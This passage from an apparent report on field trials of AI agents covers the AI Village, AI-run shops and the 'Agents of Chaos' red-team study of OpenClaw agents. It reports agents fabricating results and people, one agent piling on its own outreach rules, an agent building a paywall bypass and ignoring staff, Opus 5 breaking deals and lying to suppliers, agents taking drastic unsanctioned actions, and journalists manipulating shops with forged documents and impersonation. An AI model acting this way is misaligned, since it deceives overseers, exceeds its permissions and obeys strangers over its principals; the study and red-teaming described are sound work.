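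### Work that never ends, or ends too soon

Agents with open-ended goals must decide for themselves when they have finished, and they often decide badly. In August 2025, the organisers encouraged the agents to think of uses for a tool for asking people to do physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 suggested a work of art visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled this down to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added time capsules around the world, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, a story passed between continents and events across 24 time zones. They called each other's ideas "brilliant" while o3 designed an analytics dashboard. According to AI Digest's timeline, they later spent two full days trying to share a working link to the project's online form.

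Each addition made sense given the ones before it. For example, a worldwide hunt needs locations, and a list of locations needs organising. But no agent had the job of asking whether the project was still worth doing, and praise from other agents made it harder to cut anything.

The agents were also slow to drop old projects. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account by another outside observer, reports that in November 2025, when the goal was to write blog posts, most of them were still debugging code left over from the poverty goal. They seemed to be following o3. Claude Opus 4.5, which joined on 25 November while this was going on, paid more attention to the blog.

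At other times agents gave up early. Sonnet 4.5 had a series of sessions with technical faults, repeatedly promised to make progress, and then quit with 80 minutes left. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others followed. The organisers added automatic messages to nudge idle agents back to work, but by August 2026 these were also going to agents that had good reasons to wait, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which thought it needed consent before acting. The organisers switched the nudges off.

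Luna, whose goal was outreach to other AI agents, became too cautious. The organisers had restricted outreach because agents were contacting people too freely, but Luna added stricter rules of its own until its memory file was full of reasons not to message anyone.

### What the agents achieved

The first goal was to raise money for charity. Four agents collected $1,984 in 38 days, while viewers were still in the chat. They sent $1,481 to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* discusses how much of this the agents caused and how much people gave for other reasons, such as pity. The organisers report that most of the donations came from people watching the Village.

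The agents also held their event despite the missing contact list. Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco in June 2025 for a performance of the agents' interactive story. The merchandise contest brought in about $200, and Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week. An experiment on how much people trust AI attracted 39 of the 126 human participants the agents needed, and the agents had forgotten to include the conditions they meant to compare.

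Agents in the games contest raised their totals partly by copying others' discoveries, so the contest was not a fair comparison between models.

Newer models did better over the year. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament, while Sonnet 3.7 played 8. Opus 4.5 also made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with Sonnet 3.7's 8. These counts don't measure the quality of the work. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves.

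### A second fundraiser and a second event

In 2026 the organisers set a charity goal again, this time with newer models and no viewers in the chat. The agents built several websites, a quiz and a promotional video, but raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders, about a quarter of the earlier total. The target on their fundraising page was $5,000.

Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were following the Village. Viewers could no longer join in, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents instead of people. Claude agents wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents. Kozobarich noticed that the agents put more work into proving the donation links were genuine than into finding donors, although the organisers' rules against contacting strangers limited what they could try. Tekofsky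 calls the comparison a field experiment, and too much changed between the two campaigns to conclude that newer agents are worse at raising money.

A second live event, on 13 June 2026, drew 15 of the more than 70 people who had signed up. It depended heavily on Larissa Schiavo, an experienced organiser of events in San Francisco, who signed the venue's rental agreement and did the shopping. There were memory problems here too. According to AI Digest, Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its cue for the opening welcome because it was updating its memory file. Kimi K2.6 missed a cue for the same reason.

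### One agent of each kind

Tekofsky describes the Village's findings as existence proofs, not controlled measurements. The Village's most basic limit is that it has one instance of each model, with one memory file. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, spent most of two weeks in the merchandise contest failing to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the failures as software bugs, which led it to expect more bugs. A fresh copy of the same model might never have developed that habit. Statements such as "Gemini agents catastrophise" or "Claude agents exaggerate" therefore describe the histories of a few agents as much as the models themselves.

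The closest thing to a control is a second instance of Opus 4.5, which the organisers ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two instances. This suggests the Village's scaffold wasn't limiting the model much, but the organisers don't report comparing how the two agents' beliefs and habits developed.

Having many agents may not have helped, either. In a few trials, the organisers gave a Village goal to one agent alone, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group. They don't report how many trials they ran or how they measured success. The result fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which teams and single agents did about equally well on average. In the Village, weaker agents could also hold back stronger ones, as o3 did with its list. The organisers now usually put the leading models in one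 chat room and the rest in another.

The agents may also behave differently because they suspect the Village is a test. By late 2025, they often assumed they were in training or under evaluation, and Gemini 3 Pro referred to the date "in this simulation". An agent that doubts whether its emails reach real people may be less careful about what it puts in them.

The public record also contains errors. Language models write the summaries in AI Digest's timeline, which carry a warning that they may be inaccurate. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that the charities sent "zero responses", although Heifer replied twice. The timeline also credits Opus 4.1 with finishing a game of Mahjongg Solitaire, but Tekofsky found that it had not matched a single pair of tiles. Both errors come from model-written summaries, and the agents' memory files sometimes contain factual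 errors too.

The published episodes are also a selective sample, because the agents produce far more material than the organisers can read, and the organisers tend to publish what is striking or funny. When the organisers compared the Village with OpenAI's agents in August 2026, they acknowledged that they had looked for matching cases with the benefit of hindsight. Researchers can now request the full transcripts, which cover more than a year, and could use them to count how often false claims spread and how often another agent stops them.

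### Twenty-two goals at once

On 6 July 2026 the organisers gave each of 22 agents its own goal to maximise over four months. Some agents kept producing more and more, since a goal that rewards quantity gives an agent even less reason to stop. By 6 November, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 web pages about animal welfare, and GLM-5.2 had listed 81,364 "patterns" in an atlas of AI wellbeing. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.8 had published a book of more than 4,600 poems, according to AI Digest.

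Agents also came to check each other's work regularly. Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures and published programs that let other agents verify its counterexamples. On 27 October, four agents ran one of these programs and found no fault. GPT-6 Astra then read the code and found that part of the argument worked in only one direction. Opus 5 later started labeling reruns as "determinism checks, not independent verification", because running the same program again mostly repeats the first check.

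Outside mathematics, other agents caught false reports of a kind that would probably have spread in 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed that its GitHub campaign had drawn seven comments from software maintainers. In September, Opus 4.8 found that the comments had never appeared. One of DeepSeek's tools had stopped working without producing an error, and DeepSeek had invented the missing figures. DeepSeek then lowered its own score for the campaign from 98.2 to about 30. Newer models, separate goals and the habit of checking may all have contributed to the improvement, but their effects can't be separated in the Village.

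The agents' dealings with people improved less. The organisers rejected many outreach requests, including two from DeepSeek that they called unwelcome. Kimi K3 had built a program to get around website paywalls. In the last week, a staff member asked it four times to delete the program or stop using it, and the timeline records no reply.

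## A shop run by agents for human customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by letting them run small businesses, had an agent run an office shop. The agent dealt with customers every day, whereas the AI Village's agents met outsiders only occasionally. It was supposed to make a profit, but many of the customers wanted to see what they could get for free. The shop's accounts make its results easier to judge than the Village's.

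### What the agent ran and what people did

The first shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could also search the web and keep notes on the shop's finances.

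Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, but nobody told Claudius this. *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, dates this phase to 13 March–17 April 2025 and notes that the fridge had no lock, so the shop relied on customers to pay.

Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to aicentral's *AI Runs the Store*. The steepest drop came from metal cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without research and priced a large batch below cost. Vedomosti partly blames the designers, who had given Claudius no way to look up what it had paid for an item.

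Claudius also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it said it would stop offering discount codes, then offered them again within days.

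On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

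### How a request for credit became a $49,000 loss

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at more than $14,000 and says no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. It also describes one disastrous sale, with the customers' names changed. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, was holding a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1.

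A customer called Mark saw nothing he wanted and asked to buy credit for later. The agent applied the happy-hour price to the credit itself, and offered him $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, then asked for 1,000 of those credits for $1,000. At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have cost the shop nothing. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed that he should get 1,000 × $50, or $50,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 bill, and $13 of other orders, out of his new credit:

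$50,000 − $1,000 − $13 = $48,987

Ben had paid nothing and now had $48,987 in credit and $13 of orders, which together make up the $49,000 loss that Andon Labs reports. The agent's first mistake was to sell money as if it were an ordinary product. It could then have avoided the loss by keeping to a harmless interpretation of Ben's request, but it gave that up as soon as he objected. A customer had also asked it to rate people's trust and business value in every message, and it gave Ben ten out of ten on both. Andon Labs thought the agent gave more weight to these scores than to profit.

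Most of the loss was never realized. After a customer questioned the shop's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and reported that happy-hour goods would cost about $493,345, compared with $40 in revenue. The orders included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent eventually cancelled happy-hour orders, but its report still described Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection".

### A chief executive and a merchandise agent

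Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) described a larger business with shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for stock, and could collect payment before ordering. People still delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved purchases.

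Claudius also had two new colleagues. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and made Claudius report to it in a Slack channel for agents. Anthropic hoped Cash would stop Claudius from giving so much away.

As the second phase went on, the shop largely stopped having weeks with losses. After Cash arrived as chief executive, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. One full refund can cancel the savings from withholding ten 10% discounts on items of the same price. Anthropic does not give the sums, but it suspects that the shop made money despite Cash.

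Cash was no more careful than Claudius. After sales of $2,649.20, it wrote that the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 target, but the shortfall was $12,350.80. When an engineer asked to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning, moving from business to "eternal transcendence".

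Andon Labs had seen the same pattern in a deployment with one agent as chief executive and two as operations agents. Over months of work, it saw neither operations agent try to overrule or bypass the chief executive. But the chief executive did little to question their proposals, so it was not much of a check on bad ideas. When a customer suggested selling gym memberships, an operations agent predicted over $500 a month "with zero risk". The chief executive repeated the prediction and praised the idea.

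Clothius was more successful, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also had design tools, which gave the shop a new ability, whereas Cash mostly added a second opinion from the same model. The chief executive in Anthropic's game-building experiment also made little difference.

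### Price checks compared with a manager

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. Claudius's prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

Suppose a customer offers $40 for a cube that costs $60. If Claudius has to look up the cost, it learns that the sale would lose $20. If it asks its manager, Cash, instead, Cash may see only a message about a loyal customer and a fair offer, and is likely to find it as persuasive as Claudius did. Cash could look up the cost too, but then the lookup would reveal the loss, rather than the manager's review. Looking up the cost brings in information from outside the conversation, and outside information also helped the Village's agents correct false beliefs.

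This comparison is still a judgment based on field observation. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management over the same months, while its employees grew tired of pressing for deals. A proper test would run similar shops, some with only a manager, some with only price checks, some with both and some with neither. Anthropic reports no such test, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from each change.

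Procedures also catch only the mistakes that somebody expected. Looking up wholesale onion prices did not stop Cash from agreeing to the illegal contract. Andon Labs relied on a person for expensive or unusual actions. At one of its machines, people made Slack profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs placed no order, because a person still had to approve the purchase.

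### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's own staff had already found that outsiders could interfere with the shop's chain of command. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, someone suggested "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had proposed, and claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for it. The same person then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the job back to Cash.

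In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists attack the system. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in its newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. The first version of Claudius used Sonnet 3.7 and had no chief executive. It refused to order PlayStations or cigarettes until the paper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One journalist, Katherine Long, took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, it cut every price to zero.

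Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red. Purchases at this stage needed approval from Joanna Stern, the reporter running the trial. Her approval did not protect the shop's money, presumably because her job was to see what the agent would do, not to make a profit.

After a week, the Journal switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Cash in charge, and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 by itself. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests. Long then produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's power to approve decisions.

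Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Cash told Claudius to ignore the minutes unless Long could get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting. Both agents reacted sensibly at first, but after further discussion Cash accepted the board's decision anyway, and everything was free again. The Journal's account mentions no confirmation from any of the four.

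Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up with conversations and instructions. That may explain why a good decision did not last, but the design made the problem worse. Cash and the imaginary board both exercised authority over Claudius through text, and anyone in the newsroom could write more text. If the checkout software had rejected any price below cost, board minutes could not have overridden it. Personal agents face a similar problem when strangers give them instructions.

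### Deliberate testing and ordinary custom

The most spectacular losses came from people trying to cause them. Anthropic's employees began trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day at each site. The company welcomed these attempts as free safety testing but accepted that they made the shops less realistic. A forged board meeting in a newsroom therefore shows only that such an attack can work.

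Some failures happened without anyone tricking Claudius. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, and turned down the chance to sell Irn-Bru at a large profit. At the Journal, it told an employee that it had left cash for her beside the machine. Requests for discounts are harder to classify as trickery, because ordinary customers haggle too.

Agents also made things up when asked simple questions, which a price check would not have prevented. The people asking worked for Andon Labs and may have been testing them. When one employee asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent running OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model described a pricing team. Asked for the team's names, it noted in its reasoning that it had no names, then gave four. An agent running GPT-5 described an Amazon cart-filling tool that Andon Labs had never given it, and kept adding details when challenged.

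The customers' behaviour also affects how to read the accounts. If staff stopped asking for free goods just as Anthropic improved the shop, profits would have risen even without better management.

### Bigger shops in 2026

Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the office machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his comment and describes a new trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel notepaper to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected it. It did worse with ordinary work, losing track of several orders when faced with dozens of requests at once and recording items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the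 conference, and the supplies arrived just in time.

Newer models may have become less generous without always becoming more honest. Andon Labs also ran the vending-machine simulation in which Claude Opus 5 broke truces. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its two rivals and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in all and lied to suppliers. Breaking a price-fixing deal can help customers, but that doesn't excuse lying to suppliers.

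Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of larger businesses, where a lead agent directs subagents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by a Claude agent called Luna (not the Village's GPT-5.6 Luna). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the shop's budget as $100,000 and its rent as $7,500 a month. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

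The shop soon lost about $13,000. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna put the break-even point at about $500 a day. If that meant sales, the estimate was too low, since rent alone costs about $250 a day, leaving about $250 for stock and two full-time workers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a local reporter who visited in September and found no customers and a shop still losing money fast.

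A café in Stockholm, run by a Gemini agent called Mona, also struggled. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports about $5,700 in sales within weeks of opening, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) recounts that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers.

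In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The founders say they opened it to find out what agents can't yet do. A shop can serve either purpose even if it loses money.

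## Personal agents that answer to several people

A shop's agent is expected to deal with customers who bargain, but a personal agent has one owner and can often access that owner's email, files and calendar. When other people can also message it, it has to work out whose instructions to follow, and the owner may not be available to ask.

A group led by researchers at Northeastern University tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw connects the owner's chosen language model to chat apps, email, files and a lasting memory. By default, it also wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. Buntz (2026) reports in *Open season* that OpenClaw had 2 million weekly users by mid-February 2026.

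### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February trying to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files and access to a server on Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could run commands freely and rewrite their own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Chris Wendler owned Ash, a colleague called Andy owned Doug and Mira, and Jarvis served Danny, a fictional owner with invented personal data.

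People initiated most of what the agents did. The agents rarely scheduled work for themselves unless an owner told them to, so the study is mainly about how they respond when someone approaches them. The test was staged, and Shapira and colleagues present its results as evidence that these failures can happen, not as estimates of how often they do.

Shapira and colleagues have corrected their February preprint in a revised web version. The preprint reported that two agents, told to keep replying to each other, had done so for at least nine days. In the revised version, the exchange lasted about an hour before the agents stopped by themselves. The team had planned to have Claude Code compare the paper with the logs, which may be how they found the error.

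### The problem of authority

The study calls everyone other than an agent's owner a non-owner. A good human assistant makes this distinction without much thought, and will tell a caller when the office opens but won't read out the boss's letters. An agent in a shared channel must likewise decide who may instruct it, whose secrets it holds, and who might be harmed if it obeys.

Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a working understanding of whom they serve, whom they deal with, who may be affected, and what they owe to each. OpenClaw's instruction files name the owner, but the model receives that name as ordinary text in its context window, alongside everyone else's messages. The agents tended to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively".

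Some agents formed their own ideas about who was in charge. David Bau, who heads the lab, received urgent emails in which an agent complained that nobody was paying attention to it. In Wired's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage*, he said the agents had apparently found out from the web that he ran the lab. One agent talked about taking its concerns to the press.

### Doing what anyone asks

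Natalie Shapira asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to run commands, list and move files, and hand over information. They did most of it without consulting their owner, Andy, even when a request had no apparent purpose. She also asked them to remember their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. Neither agent warned Andy before her emails filled the storage and the mail server failed.

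Another researcher complained to Ash about a lost message and said time was short. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number but sent the whole email that contained it, along with bank and medical details. Doug was suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with Andy, but revealed Andy's private email address while refusing.

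These agents seem to have judged whether a request looked harmful, not whether the person had any right to make it. A request for a Social Security number looks wrong whoever makes it, but a request for the text of an email is ordinary office work when it comes from the owner, and it looks the same when it comes from someone else.

Some of this obedience is less damning than it looks, because the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked", according to the study's project site, *Agents of Chaos* (2026). An agent that moved a file for Shapira may have been doing roughly what Andy wanted. The mandate is much less likely to have covered Danny's bank details.

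### A secret kept at the owner's expense

Shapira gave Ash a made-up password by email and asked it to keep the secret from Wendler. Ash agreed and promised to reply "silently via email only", but it posted the reply in a public channel, which revealed that there was a secret. Shapira then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for that, and as she kept pressing, it said it could reset its whole email setup. It asked her twice to confirm, then did the reset without Wendler's knowledge.

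The reset removed the mail software from Ash's machine, and Wendler had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. (The project site overstates the damage by describing Ash as having destroyed its mail server.) The next day, Wendler asked Ash to write about what it had been doing, and it published an account of the incident on Moltbook.

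Ash could have asked Shapira to change the password. It did pause before doing something drastic, as an owner would want, but it checked with the person making the request. Shapira and colleagues relate this to a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5 by Reuth Mirsky, a co-author. They place the agents at level 2, meaning they can carry out well-defined tasks but don't reliably notice when to hand a decision to a person. The agents nevertheless took actions suited to level 4.

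Christoph Riedl, another co-author, told Northeastern Global News that the agents' common sense gets "especially bad" when several users are in conflict. This was an impression from the study, which did not run the same tasks with a single user for comparison.

Ash also made concessions to one of six researchers whose names it had published without asking them. He complained, with good reason, and then rejected every remedy as too small. Ash removed the names from its memory files, showed him what it had changed, agreed to leave the server and told other people that it would no longer answer them, but it refused to delete its entire memory. After more than an hour, Wendler told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash replied, "Understood. I'll stay." Ash therefore gave Wendler's word more weight than the other researcher's, but only after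 Wendler intervened.

An agent that correctly identifies its owner can still harm other people by doing what the owner asks. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the system's normal limit. It was acting for its owner, but it harmed the gym and anyone else who wanted a place. Agents acting for their owners can also harm volunteers and public bodies.

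### Skills, rules and warnings passed between agents

Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers. A researcher asked it to teach Mira, whose machine was set up differently. Doug's first instructions failed on that machine. Mira reported exactly what had gone wrong, and Doug suggested another address, which worked.

Ash passed on something worse, a constitution for the Discord server that a researcher had proposed they write together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit it and later added new rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, and the researcher reworded them after each refusal until it complied. (The preprint had reported that Ash complied readily.) Ash then removed people from the server, including Shapira, and tried to get Flux to shut down by emailing it. It also explained the constitution to Jarvis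 and shared the link without being told to.

According to the project site, a weakness in one agent may spread "automatically" to agents connected to it. The evidence for that is thin, since Ash sent only one link, to Jarvis, and Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis did anything harmful with it. Another claim on the site is that no improvement in models will stop an agent from trusting a document that a user controls. Ash's refusals suggest that better judgment helps somewhat, but a safeguard that fails after enough rewording offers little protection.

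Agents can pass on warnings too. Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. When Andy reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug noticed that Shapira had made the same request to both and, without being asked, warned Mira that she was probing their systems. Mira called this a "lesson learned" and said it would stop complying. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have carried over to later sessions.

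Doug was right that Shapira was probing them. After the two weeks ended, she tested the effect of a false warning. Posing as Wendler, she told Ash that a person she had invented was planning to harm Wendler and others, and asked it to spread the word. Ash emailed its contacts, and within minutes lab members were asking her about the message.

### Circular confirmation

Ash could sometimes tell its owner, Wendler, from an impostor. When a researcher took Wendler's display name in a channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, Ash noticed that the account was different. But in a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the refusal and accepted the researcher as Wendler. It then wiped its memory files, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

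In a harder case, a researcher posing as Andy emailed the agents Doug and Mira, saying that someone had stolen Andy's accounts and that they should stop listening to whoever was using them. Both agents refused. When challenged, they asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation and got the answer "I am still me, your creator." They treated this as proof, even though the email had warned that Andy's accounts were stolen. One agent called it "good redundancy" that the other had also caught the trick.

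They reached the right conclusion, but the check told them nothing. Suppose that beforehand the odds were 99 to 1 that Andy still controlled his account. The reply changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if Andy has the account) / P(reply if a thief has it)

Andy and a thief would both almost certainly say that they were Andy, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1. If the second agent relies on the same account, its check doesn't change the odds either. When agents in the AI Village repeated each other's claims, the first agent's check might have provided some evidence. Here the first check provided none, and the agents' agreement only made them more confident.

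The agents had better reasons for doubt in the email itself. Mira pointed out that it was urgent, appealed to authority and asked them to distrust established contacts. These reasons would have justified a provisional refusal, but if the story had been true, refusing would have meant that the agents kept obeying the thief. The researcher offered other ways to prove that he was Andy, and Doug replied, "You're offering authentication methods you control." That reasoning is sound, but it leaves an owner who really is locked out with no way to prove it. It would be better for the owner to set up a check beforehand that a thief is unlikely to control, such as a second person whom the agents can reach outside Discord.

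Flux mistook its own earlier posts in a shared channel for those of a second Flux, and began publishing its source code to compare itself with the other agent. Ash worked out what was happening but did not intervene, and Flux resolved the confusion on its own after about six minutes.

### Refusals, and two ways of counting

The agents also refused many requests. Ash rejected every attempt to make it spread hidden instructions to other agents, including more than 14 variations of messages with fake marks of authority. It also refused to forge the sender of an email, however harmless Shapira made the exercise sound. Jarvis had disclosed a bank account number but refused to change that number in the stored email, although it was technically able to.

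Most of these requests looked like well-known attacks. The agents did worse when a request looked like routine administration or came from someone who seemed upset. Readers can't calculate a success rate from the refusals either, because the researchers didn't document every failed attempt. Several researchers failed to pass as Ash's owner before one succeeded.

The paper and the project site divide the same 16 cases differently:

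| Cases | In the paper | On the project site |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8, 10 and 11 | Main case studies | Vulnerabilities |
| 9 (Doug teaches Mira) | Main case study | Safe behaviour |
| 12–16 | Attempts that failed | Safe behaviour |

The paper's eleven main case studies are therefore the site's ten vulnerabilities plus Doug's lesson, and the site's six cases of safe behaviour are that lesson plus the five failed attempts. The ten-to-six split doesn't measure how safe the agents were, since the site lists the circular check as safe because the agents reached the right answer. One of the ten vulnerabilities involved no intruder. Quinn's replies about a jailed Hong Kong publisher broke off with an "unknown error", which Shapira and colleagues attribute to Moonshot AI's service. If they are right, the company behind a model can also overrule the agent's owner.

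### Was it a fair test?

In May 2026, OpenClaw's security guidance assumed a single trusted operator. It warned that the software was not a security barrier between "mutually untrusted or adversarial users" who share an agent, and that everyone who can message an agent shares its permissions. Shapira and colleagues let untrusted people into their agents' channels and gave the agents more access than the default settings do. In the revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations and call their setup "homebrewed". The preprint's description of the setup had not mentioned this.

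*The Premise*, a web commentary on the dispute, attributes a sharper version of the objection to OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and another core team member, Vignesh. It reports second-hand that Vignesh called it "pretty disingenuous" to set up the software in ways it isn't meant for and then claim to have tested its security, and that both complained that the study did not compare OpenClaw with similar systems. The second criticism is fair, because without a comparison the study can't show whether OpenClaw is worse than its rivals, but Shapira and colleagues don't claim that it is.

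On realism, they say they meant to match situations that "publicly deployed agents will inevitably face". Other evidence supports them. Wired reported in March that OpenClaw's guidelines called contact with multiple people inherently insecure, but that nothing technical prevented it. The May guidance discussed the "real risk" of letting everyone in a company's Slack workspace message one agent, and described conditions under which a company could share one. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on users "running entire companies" through OpenClaw. None of these sources gives the number of agents that take messages from people who don't trust each other, so they make such use plausible but don't show that it is common.

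The objection also doesn't cover the false story about Andy's stolen accounts, which arrived by email. An agent with one owner and no Discord server could have received the same story if it read its incoming mail.

The two sides agree about much of what goes wrong. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* described most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and to assume that people can manipulate the model. That order would have helped Ash, because if the software had let only Wendler's account open a private conversation, the impostor's message would never have reached the model. The May guidance had already listed recognising people by name instead of by account as a dangerous setting.

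OpenClaw has since widened the uses it supports. In July, it described group chats and multi-user operation as "supported deployments" among people who trust each other. Its September guidance covers both a single operator and "a mutually trusting team", and includes named roles that limit what each teammate's connection can do. In that guidance, OpenClaw still tells people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways (the programs that connect agents to their chats and tools).

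By default, an OpenClaw agent running outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can read and search every other agent's sessions on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. Two colleagues may trust each other with the company's code, but one may still not want the other's agent to find a conversation about a pay dispute. A team can restrict this access, but someone has to think of changing the setting.

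## Fast rollout where few people can oversee it

An organisation that adopts AI quickly may not assign anyone to think about such settings. Carrigan predicts that if organisations set agents to work without the oversight that experienced users give them, "things will rapidly break". Universities and charities are obvious places to test this prediction, because many have few staff to spare for supervising new software. Agents also affect organisations that never chose to use them, including a volunteer software project and a city police department.

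### How agents come to overlap

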